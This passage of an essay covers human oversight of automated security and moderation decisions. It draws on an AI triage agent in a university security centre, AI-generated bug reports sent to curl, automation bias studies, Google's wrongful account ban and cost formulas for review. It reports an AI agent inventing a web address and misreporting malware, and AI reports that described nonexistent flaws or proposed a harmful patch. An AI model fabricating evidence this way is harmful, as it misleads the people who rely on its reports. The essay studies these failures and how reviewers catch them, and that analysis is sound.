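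If an analyst has to approve containment, she might open the alerts at 2:20 and act at 2:30. By then, a real attacker would have had half an hour. If the activity was the contractor's, the hospital loses nothing, provided she recognises this and doesn't just approve the containment the software proposes.

If the system acts first, it locks the account and isolates the server at 2:00, and the analyst reviews both actions by 3:00. This stops a real attacker almost at once. But if the activity was the contractor's, nurses may have to work without medication records for up to an hour, which could delay a dose or lead to a wrong one.

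Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *D* the extra damage an attacker does while the system waits for approval, and *C* the cost of wrongly stopping the account or server until the review. Waiting has an expected cost of *pD*, and containing first has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Containing first is therefore cheaper when:

$$p > \frac{C}{C+D}$$

With some invented costs:

| What the system would stop | Cost of a 30-minute delay (*D*) | Cost of a wrongful stop (*C*) | Contain first if *p* is above |
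|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll account, ordinary night | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Payroll account, night before payday | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| Medication server | 100 | 200 | 67% |

If the alerts have a 40% chance of being right, the hospital should lock the account immediately but wait for the analyst before isolating the server. It might do better to block only the suspicious computer from reaching the server. That would stop this attack and keep the nurses connected, but it would fail if the attacker had already moved to another machine.

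The threshold for isolating the server also depends on staffing. If nobody will read the alerts until 6:00 and the damage from waiting rises to 400, the threshold falls to 33%, but only if someone would still review the isolation within the hour. If the server stayed isolated for four hours because nobody was on shift, a wrongful stop might do 800 in damage, and the threshold would return to 67%. A hospital that automates containment therefore still needs someone on duty who can undo it.

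At the centre Yang and colleagues measured, only about one in 10,000 ordinary alerts was a true attack, which is far below all these thresholds. Containing first makes sense only with far more precise detectors, such as those behind Microsoft's automatic containment. Even then, a hospital should check how those detectors perform on its own network, where old medical software may behave unusually.

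### What analysts asked GPT-4

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a security company, sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries were about computer commands, often asking what a command does. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as making an incident description clearer, and 11% were about code.

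The researchers conclude that analysts used the model to understand evidence and made the important decisions themselves. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the study, says analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions.

But GPT-4 could not have taken over those decisions, because it had no access to the company's internal systems and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. The study analysed what people asked but did not check what they then decided. The participants were volunteers, 34 of them used the model only lightly, and one analyst sent about 600 of the queries. The study is good evidence of what those analysts found a chatbot useful for in 2023, but weak evidence of how much they would delegate to a system that can investigate an alert itself.

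### An AI companion in a university centre

A later study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), tested such a system. It describes 14 months of fieldwork at a large university, where two doctoral students worked as tier 1 analysts and built an AI agent called the Companion. When an alert flags a suspicious outside address, the Companion checks the address's reputation, finds which internal computer contacted it and looks up that computer's owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can search the centre's systems but cannot change anything in them.

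Six experienced analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets between late April and July 2026. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of their closing reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%.

| The Companion's verdict | Tickets | Recommended action removed by the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 10 |

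The analysts often knew things that the Companion could not look up. They closed 26 of the 40 uncertain tickets as harmless, and 15 of those involved the same kind of alert, about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such a service is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices, though it would be suspicious on many corporate networks.

On seven tickets, the Companion called the activity malicious and the analyst called it harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider six of these judgment calls and one a clear error. In the clear error, the alert linked to a known piece of malware as background information, and the Companion reported the malware as present on the university's computer. On another ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst caught the mistake by asking where the address had come from.

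The researchers take such corrections as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so a mistake that both the Companion and the analyst made could have gone unnoticed. The analysts also corrected mostly in one direction, removing 34 recommended actions and adding none. In two cases, they removed actions because the university had already disabled the account or blocked the traffic. In the other cases, they either prevented pointless work or dismissed a real threat, and the study does not establish which.

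Analysts hardly used the Companion until they could check its work quickly. In its first four weeks, when it reported its search results as text, they completed only three tickets with it. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it consulted, which the language model could not invent, and analysts used it on 105 more tickets.

The three most frequent users had median ticket-closing times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. The researchers estimate that the Companion saved them 30–50% of their time, but the estimate relies on the analysts' own guesses about how long the work used to take. The analyst with the slowest median had estimated eight minutes for a routine ticket without AI. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, so they may have picked those it handled well.

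*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that help from a language model can improve people's accuracy. In a controlled experiment, 34 people looking for phishing emails raised fewer false alarms with the model's help, and 24 people looking for intrusions missed fewer attacks. The researchers see the benefit mainly for non-experts, so an experienced analyst might gain less.

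### What happened to curl's bug bounty?

Security teams also have to assess reports from strangers who claim to have found a flaw in their software. AI has made these reports much easier to write. The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described the effects on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

In 2019, curl started a bug bounty that paid people for reporting vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). It paid out more than $100,000 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. During 2025, the team received more and more AI-written reports that looked professional but were wrong. The slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) include one that described a crash that never happened in a function that did not exist.

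| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in about five and a half years | 15.4% |
| 2025 | About two a week in the first half | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day by May | 15–16% |

Each report the curl team received in 2025 took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each. In one week that July, the team received eight reports, which would have taken 12 to 96 hours of work in total. Some of the team's seven members had only about three hours a week for curl.

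Stenberg first tried to discourage bad reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. Banned users could open new accounts, though public shaming helped a little. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours and none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*. The project ended the bounty at the end of that month and moved its reporting from HackerOne, a bounty platform, to GitHub.

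The move to GitHub went badly, partly because the team could not publish rejected reports there. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without the rewards. The number of reports had fallen sharply by then but soon rose again. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) reported that the worthless submissions had gone and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered.

In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools for the improvement in reports, noting that countless other projects had seen the same change. This seems right, since most of those projects had not just cancelled a bounty. Ending the rewards probably discouraged some careless reporters, but it cannot explain why so many good reports arrived.

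Better vulnerability reports have made more work for people. An obviously bad report takes minutes to reject, while a plausible one can take hours or days to understand. Someone has to reproduce the problem, decide whether an attacker could exploit it, find out when it was introduced and write an advisory. In May, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the team was under unprecedented strain. His wife had become worried about his working hours.

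In one week in October, the curl project received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The project responded by requiring reporters to submit low- and medium-severity problems in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only high- and critical-severity ones stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the public ones. But more than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, and the team could no longer cope alone.

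People who object to AI have told Stenberg to ignore vulnerability reports made with it. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replies that leaving a real vulnerability unfixed because AI found it would make users less safe. He adds that AI tools are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, and that human reporters are too.

A scan by Anthropic in November shows how much this judgment matters. Its OSS Scanner service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

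| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Although 91% of the reports identified a real problem, only 11% identified a vulnerability. Part of the gap exists because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. The completely wrong report recommended replacing safe code with a version that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about, so a project that applied such patches without review would have become less secure.

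### Why are security decisions harder to appeal?

A researcher who disagrees with curl's verdict can appeal. The organisations that assign public identification numbers to vulnerabilities have an appeals process, and Stenberg says that if curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a number, someone else will issue one. The researcher also knows that curl rejected the report and can usually read why, whereas many people affected by a security decision don't know that it was made or the reasons for it.

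Someone harmed by a security error may not know there is anything to appeal, whereas someone whose post disappears can usually see that it has gone. If an email filter mistakes a job application for phishing and hides it, the applicant thinks the employer was not interested, and the employer never learns that she applied. Similarly, a student at the university could have his device traced to his name because of a harmless connection and never hear about it.

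Even when people know about a decision, a full explanation may help an attacker. Suppose a company locks an employee's account because she logged in from a new computer and set up automatic forwarding of her email within ten minutes. If the notice includes this reason, an attacker who has stolen a password learns to wait longer before forwarding the victim's email. Security teams therefore often benefit from keeping detection rules secret. Platforms have this problem with spammers too, but in most content disputes, the user needs to know the rule to follow it.

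An attacker can also exploit the appeal process by calling the help desk, claiming to be the locked-out employee and asking for a new password. Hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack Instagram accounts in much this way. The person handling the appeal therefore has to verify the caller's identity before considering whether the lock was a mistake, and an honest employee who has lost her phone may struggle to prove who she is.

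These are good reasons to withhold a detection rule, but they rarely justify hiding that a decision was made. The company could tell the employee that its security team locked her account at 2:00 and give her a number to call. Someone who did not make the original decision could then read the full record and ask her where she was, which computer she used and whether she had changed any settings. This would let her correct a mistake without learning what triggered the lock. She would still be at a disadvantage, because she cannot challenge evidence she has not seen, and the reviewer may not think to ask the question that would clear her.

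The need for secrecy also tends to fade. A company may have to stay silent while it watches an intruder, but it can often tell the people it wrongly investigated once the case is over. curl's policy is to publish both correct and incorrect reports after dealing with them. In an online discussion quoted by Elektroniktidningen, Willy Tarreau, who maintains the program HAProxy, wrote that open-source projects are gradually abandoning embargoes, the periods in which they keep a flaw secret while they fix it. If a widely available tool found the flaw, someone else may soon publish it. His argument applies less to a company's detection rules, which attackers cannot find just by scanning public code.

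A security team that receives few complaints learns little about its mistakes. People who don't know that a filter hid their email won't appeal, so the team will have no successful appeals to count, however bad the filter is. The team has to look for mistakes itself by sampling hidden emails, locked accounts and closed alerts.

It also needs records of where there was doubt. On 26 of the 108 university tickets, the analyst removed the Companion's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. The analyst may well have been right each time, but an auditor who read only the final report would not know the verdict had been in question. The Companion's logs keep the original draft, so the auditor should read it alongside the final report.

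## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

An auditor can count the changes between the Companion's drafts and the analysts' final reports, but has to reinvestigate the alerts to learn whether those changes were right. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers know the correct answers in advance. In most experiments, people catch some of an AI system's mistakes, often fewer than half, and also overturn correct decisions. If the system is already accurate, reviewers can easily introduce more mistakes than they fix.

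### When does review reduce errors?

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 60% of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 3% of the right decisions. She fixes 300 mistakes but creates 285 new ones, so the error rate falls only from 5% to 4.85%.

Now suppose engineers improve the system until it makes only 100 mistakes. The same reviewer, working just as carefully, fixes 60 of them but creates 297 new ones, raising the error rate from 1% to 3.37%.

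With *e* for the system's error rate, *d* for the share of mistakes the reviewer corrects and *h* for the share of right decisions she wrongly overturns, the error rate after review is:

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)h$$

Review lowers the error rate only if *ed* > (1 − *e*)*h*, which is the same as:

$$e > \frac{h}{d+h}$$

For this reviewer, the break-even point is about 4.8%. Training her to spot more mistakes would not make her review of the 1% system worthwhile. Even if she caught every mistake, she would still overturn 297 right decisions, leaving an error rate of 2.97%.

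The relevant error rate is the rate among the cases the reviewer sees. The system in the first section's worked example classified 99.5% of a billion items correctly, but 83.5% of its flags were false. If the reviewer checked only the flags, she would cut the share of wrong decisions among them from 83.5% to about 34%.

The formula also weights all mistakes equally. Suppose the 10,000 decisions are account bans, and wrongly closing an account does ten times as much harm as letting a spammer keep one. Counting each correction ten times lowers the break-even point to about 0.5%, so it makes sense to have her review even the 1% system.

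### When people follow wrong advice

Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

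| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The last column applies the formula above. The least experienced radiologists would have improved on the suggestions only if more than half of the suggestions had been wrong. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but even they erred more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

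Expertise made a smaller difference in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions. When the AI suggested a wrong label, crowdworkers got the answer wrong 75.5% of the time and tutors 66%. People who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better on the same questions.

Another result is less discouraging. *Black Box Warning* reports that clinicians in one study accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in about a quarter of cases, and presumably caught the rest. But about 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

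*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that found no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. The researchers trained software to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and it did little better than guessing. But this doesn't establish that the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment. If the chatbot mostly wrote what they would have concluded anyway, their notes would look the same whether or not they checked its work.

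### When people reject right advice

A reviewer can also distrust a system that is usually right. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it raises *h*.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers work mainly at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The professionals each chose whom to hire or lend money to in 12 pairs of applicants, and their pay depended on how the chosen applicants had performed.

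About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had and warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who used the generic AI chose women and Italians less often than people who decided alone did. But even when either AI rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

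The overseers ignored the AI too often to benefit from its accuracy, but followed it often enough to pick up its bias. An explicit warning about discrimination did not make them any more careful with the generic AI, so the AI Act's requirement that companies make overseers aware of automation bias may not help much.

The experiment is a somewhat unfair test of human oversight because participants had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, which predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91–92% against 85%). But real reviewers face similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

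Doctors can also be reluctant to take good advice from AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a moderator does.

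Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (*g* = −0.54), but it beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46).

The researchers illustrate this with two tasks from the same study:

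| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the difference came from the people. They must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to reach 90% accuracy on the birds. On the hotel reviews, they overturned more right answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at telling when to trust the AI. Human review may therefore work best where people are still clearly better than the software, as they may be with sarcasm or local slang.

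Most of these experiments predate current language models. In October 2026, the same researchers published a much larger analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and the results were much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

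The second result is less certain because it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, those that also had a result for the AI alone. AI agents also did almost all the work, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But errors in this process are unlikely to have reproduced the 2024 result by chance.

Neither average shows whether a platform should use reviewers. The experiments cover tasks from medical diagnosis to writing, and their results vary greatly. In many of them, no one could have known whether the person or the AI would do better until the scores were in. A platform that doesn't know which is better for a given kind of post can't pick the better one.

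### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Mistakes are harder to notice when they are rare. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign of trouble. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. People who missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not make their confidence more realistic.

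The numbers are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, if one good result is enough to make people relax, a moderator who sees 19 correct decisions for every wrong one will be relaxed most of the time. Staying alert was easier for the radiologists, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong.

Mistakes are also hard to catch when checking takes a lot of work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no AI advice.

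Time pressure presumably makes this worse. *Looks Fine to Me* found that people who caught a defect tended to have spent longer on the task. But this doesn't prove that more time would have helped the others, because someone who notices a problem will naturally spend longer looking into it.

The order in which reviewers see things may also matter. If a reviewer sees an answer before she has thought about the case, it can become the starting point for her own judgment. The order of right and wrong suggestions may matter less. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* reports one study in which this order did not change how readily physicians accepted later suggestions. That seems at odds with the result for agents, though the tasks were very different.

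A careful reviewer with plenty of time will still fail if the deciding fact is not in front of her.

### The father and the medical photo

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed a painful swelling in his toddler's groin. A nurse asked the family to send pictures so a doctor could look at them before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cured the infection.

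The father's phone had also copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google disabled his account two days after he took the photos. He lost his phone number and more than a decade of emails, photos and contacts. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) identifies him only as Mark.

Mark had once worked as an engineer on a tool for removing flagged videos, so he expected a person to correct the mistake quickly. He appealed and explained the infection. A few days later, Google refused to restore the account and gave no reason. Meanwhile, the police obtained everything in his account and concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark appealed again and included the police report, but Google rejected that appeal too. A father in Houston had almost the same experience that week.

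People at Google were involved before and after the ban. Google says that staff review all newly identified abuse material before the company acts on it, and the Times describes the same step. The journalist, who saw Mark's photos, thought the decision to flag them was understandable. They were explicit pictures of a child, and they did not show the conversation with a nurse that made them innocent.

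Google's head of child safety operations said reviewers had not seen a rash or redness. They had apparently looked for a medical explanation, but only in the photo. Ten more reviewers would probably have reached the same conclusion from the same photo. The Houston detective cleared the other father after reading his messages with the paediatrician.

But missing context doesn't fully account for Google's decision, because Mark had given Google his explanation and, later, the police report. Google also cited a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. Google stood by both bans.

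Google also had reason to be cautious, because restoring an abuser's account could be disastrous, while refusing to restore an innocent father's account mostly hurts him. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, speculated that Google found it easier to turn such people away than to decide what parents may photograph. A reviewer in that position may reject a good explanation because she can't be sure it is true.

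EFF, a digital rights group that opposes this kind of scanning, blamed Google's human review as well as its software. According to the same article, LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 because files matched known abuse material, but manual review confirmed only 31. Reviewers may have been more useful in this case because comparing a file with a description of what counts as abuse needs little outside context.

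Google now lets users send more information with a second appeal, which a Google reviewer evaluates, and gives more specific reasons for suspensions. Another mother learned that her suspension was for child exploitation, but Google still rejected her repeated appeals, according to the NZ Herald. Neither father got his account back, according to an update from the Times journalist relayed in Pixel Envy's blog post *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*. One did recover some of the data that Google had given to the police.

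### Showing arguments for and against

Companies often try to help reviewers by having the AI explain its answer, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations, but their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger improvements over people working alone. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor advice, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

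Alternatively, the AI can present the case for and against several answers. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 450 people in Germany using a mock-up of a social network. Each person went through 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to report the illegal ones under the right legal provision.

One group worked without AI, another saw a single suggested provision with a short reason, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions. For both AI groups, the system was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, the third group saw stronger arguments for the wrong provision than for the others.

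| What the AI showed | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when it was wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% | 22% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 20% |

The balanced arguments greatly reduced overreliance. They helped most when the AI's answer was nearly right, which was also when a single suggestion misled people most. When the AI suggested a completely irrelevant law, more people noticed the mistake without help.

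However, when the AI was right, people took longer to decide with the arguments (a median of 236 seconds) than with the single suggestion (204 seconds), though the difference was only borderline significant. They were also slightly less accurate with the arguments in those cases, but that could easily be chance. If the accuracy difference is real, the single suggestion would lead to fewer mistakes overall whenever the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, people in either group would make more mistakes than the AI alone.

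The participants were ordinary users, so trained moderators might do better. The AI they saw was also wrong half the time, an error rate no platform would accept. Although participants chose the right law more often, they did not write better reasons or choose milder penalties.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A simpler way to stop the AI's answer from influencing a reviewer is to hide it until she has recorded her own. Psychologists call such features cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they can accept a suggestion. Sekwenz and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that found cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance, but add that interfaces that demand more deliberation often take more effort and are less pleasant to use.

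Hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has decided also gives the platform a record of what she thought before and after seeing it. If she keeps changing right answers to wrong ones, the platform can show her the AI's answer less often. But a reviewer whose own judgment is poor, such as someone who spots 55% of fake hotel reviews alone, would add little by deciding first.

### Asking a second reviewer

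In blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing the first reviewer's answer. Its effect depends heavily on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each reviewer has the same abilities as the one at the start of this section, and their mistakes are independent:

| Who can overturn the system | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions overturned | 5% error rate becomes | 1% error rate becomes |
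|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 3% | 4.85% | 3.37% |
| Either of two | 84% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Two who agree | 36% | 0.09% | 3.3% | 0.73% |
| Majority, with a third settling ties | 65% | 0.26% | 2.0% | 0.61% |

Letting either reviewer overturn the system makes things worse, because each adds her own false alarms. Requiring two reviewers to agree makes review useful even for the 1% system, although they correct fewer of its mistakes. Meta's precision audits already use the arrangement in the last row.

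These are calculations, not experimental results, and they optimistically assume that reviewers make errors independently. Two reviewers who learned from the same training material will share its errors, and two who looked only at Mark's photo would probably both have upheld the ban. A second reviewer helps most when the first was careless or unlucky, and much less when both lack the same information.

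### Planting cases with known answers

A platform can also measure how often its reviewers are right by slipping cases with known answers into the queue. Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief on the AI Act that organisations should rely on human monitors only where there is proof that the monitors prevent harm in the given case, and planted cases are a practical way to get that proof. Ben Green has made a related criticism of laws that require oversight.

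The test has to include right decisions as well as mistakes, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by overturning everything. It also needs many right decisions. If a reviewer wrongly overturns six of 200 planted right decisions, her true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. Even if the platform knew that she corrects exactly 60% of mistakes, the break-even error rate could then be from about 2% to 10%. If she overturns 60 of 2,000, the break-even range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

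The planted mistakes should resemble the system's real ones. Absurd errors are easy to catch, so they would make reviewers look better than they are. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, nearly right answers fooled people most.

Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert, since people in *Looks Fine to Me* caught more defects right after a visible failure. But the effect seemed to wear off after one correct task, so a few planted cases a week would probably do little to keep them alert. Reviewers would also need to be told quickly when they missed one.

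### Time and authority

Giving reviewers more time and more authority is sensible, but the experiments above support these remedies less directly. Neither Gaudeul and colleagues nor Sekwenz and colleagues compared reviewers who had more time or authority with reviewers who had less. In the second study, reviewers took longer when they used a different interface, so it is unclear how much the extra time itself contributed.

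Authority involves more than being able to override the system. The hiring and lending professionals were free to reject the AI's advice and often did, but their overrides did not remove its bias. In interviews, they asked for guidance on when to override it and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, recommends both, along with giving people data on their own performance and biases.

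In a case like Mark's, a reviewer would also need permission to ask for the doctor's messages, time to read them, and some assurance that her employer would support her if she restored the account.

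## Which decisions should be sent to a person?

Few cases can get as much attention as Mark's needed, so a platform has to choose which ones to send to a person. Review is most worthwhile when a mistake is fairly likely, would do serious harm, and would probably be noticed by a reviewer. A common shortcut is to send the cases with the lowest confidence scores, which is easy but misses the mistakes that the software makes with high confidence.

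### What each criterion misses

| Reason to send a case to a person | What it misses |
|---|---|
| The software is unsure | Confident mistakes, such as a quotation that every model takes for praise |
| The harm could be severe | Small mistakes that affect a great many people |
| The action is hard to undo | Reversible mistakes that matter at once, such as removing an account on the weekend of a protest |
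| The post is spreading fast | A threat sent to one person |
| Nothing like it has come up before | Repeats of an old mistake, such as the Colombian police cartoon |
| The person affected is vulnerable | People whose situation the platform doesn't know about |
| Random choice | Most of the serious mistakes, because they are rare |

Some of these criteria fail together. If software misclassifies a threat as a joke, it may do so with high confidence and also rate the post as mild, so neither the uncertainty criterion nor the severity criterion would send the post to a reviewer.

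People often disagree about severity too. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators considered cyberbullying. The annotators had a rubric with examples, yet all five chose the same level (mild, moderate or severe) for only 4.1% of the comments. That share would be lower if the researchers had not excluded another 1,757 comments on which no level got the most votes.

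The researchers suggest that a model should predict how the annotators would split, such as 60% moderate and 40% severe, instead of only the most common answer. A platform could then send a moderator any comment that a sizeable minority would call severe. It is still unclear whether this would pick better cases than using the model's own uncertainty.

### A rule based on costs

Most of these criteria fit into one calculation. Let *p* be the chance the system is wrong about a case. As before, *d* is the share of mistakes a reviewer corrects and *h* the share of right decisions she overturns. Let *L* be the loss from a mistake and *k* the cost of a review.

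Review fixes a mistake with probability *pd* and creates one with probability (1 − *p*)*h*. It is worth paying for if:

$$[p\,d-(1-p)\,h]\,L>k$$

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

$$p>\frac{h+k/L}{d+h}$$

The table uses the reviewer from the previous section, who corrects 60% of mistakes, overturns 3% of right decisions and costs €1 per review. The last column shows the results when two such reviewers must agree to overturn a decision, assuming they make mistakes independently.

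| Loss from a mistake | Review if *p* is above (one reviewer, €1) | Review if *p* is above (two who agree, €2) |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | 36.5% | Never |
| €50 | 7.9% | 11.3% |
| €5,000 | 4.8% | 0.36% |

Raising the loss from €50 to €5,000 lowers the single reviewer's threshold only from 7.9% to 4.8%. However large the loss, the threshold can never fall below her break-even point from the previous section, *h*/(*d* + *h*), which is also about 4.8%. Below that point, spending more on the same kind of review would only add mistakes. For the most serious cases, a platform should therefore spend money on improving review first. If training cut her wrongful overturns from 3% to 1%, her break-even point would fall to 1.6%.

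Severity, reach, irreversibility and vulnerability all raise *L*. Novelty makes the estimate of *p* less reliable, because the software has no record on similar cases. Random sampling doesn't fit the formula, because it mainly helps the platform learn about its other decisions.

One kind of mistake is often more harmful than the other. If wrongly closing an account loses €50 and wrongly restoring a spammer loses €5, the threshold falls from 7.9% to 3.8%. In threat cases the opposite mistake can be worse, because a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a real threat may do far more harm than one who lets a false alarm stand.

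The value of *d* also varies between cases. When the deciding fact is missing from the file, as it was when Google's reviewers first saw Mark's photos, a reviewer might correct only 5% of mistakes. The threshold would then be at least 37.5%, and the platform would do better to ask the user for more information before paying for a review.

### How far can a platform trust the software's confidence?

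To use the rule, a platform needs a realistic value for *p*. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct.

*Safety-Flag* found that all six general-purpose models it tested were overconfident. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the model's odds by a single number, which engineers fit on examples with known answers. For the six models, this number ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Dividing by 2.7 lowers a stated confidence of 99% to about 85%, and dividing by 9.0 lowers it to about 62%.

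This can change which cases reach a person. A confidence of 99% implies a 1% chance of a mistake, which is too low to justify sending a case to the single reviewer, whatever the stakes. After the milder correction, the chance is 15%, and the €50 case should go to her.

Temperature scaling reduced the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But it keeps decisions in the same order of confidence, so it can't help a platform that simply sends the least confident half to reviewers. For that, the model has to be less confident about its mistakes than about its right answers:

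| Model | Wrong decisions overall | Wrong decisions in the most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.1% | 24.7% |

OLMo was among the best calibrated of the six models, yet about a quarter of the decisions in its more confident half were wrong. These errors would remain even if people corrected every mistake in the other half. The models are small and no longer new, and half of the test items were harmful, so the error rates would differ on a real platform.

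Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not reliably expose confident mistakes either. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues had two small models answer each medical exam question 20 times (*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, 2026). When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

### Fixed thresholds and learned deferral

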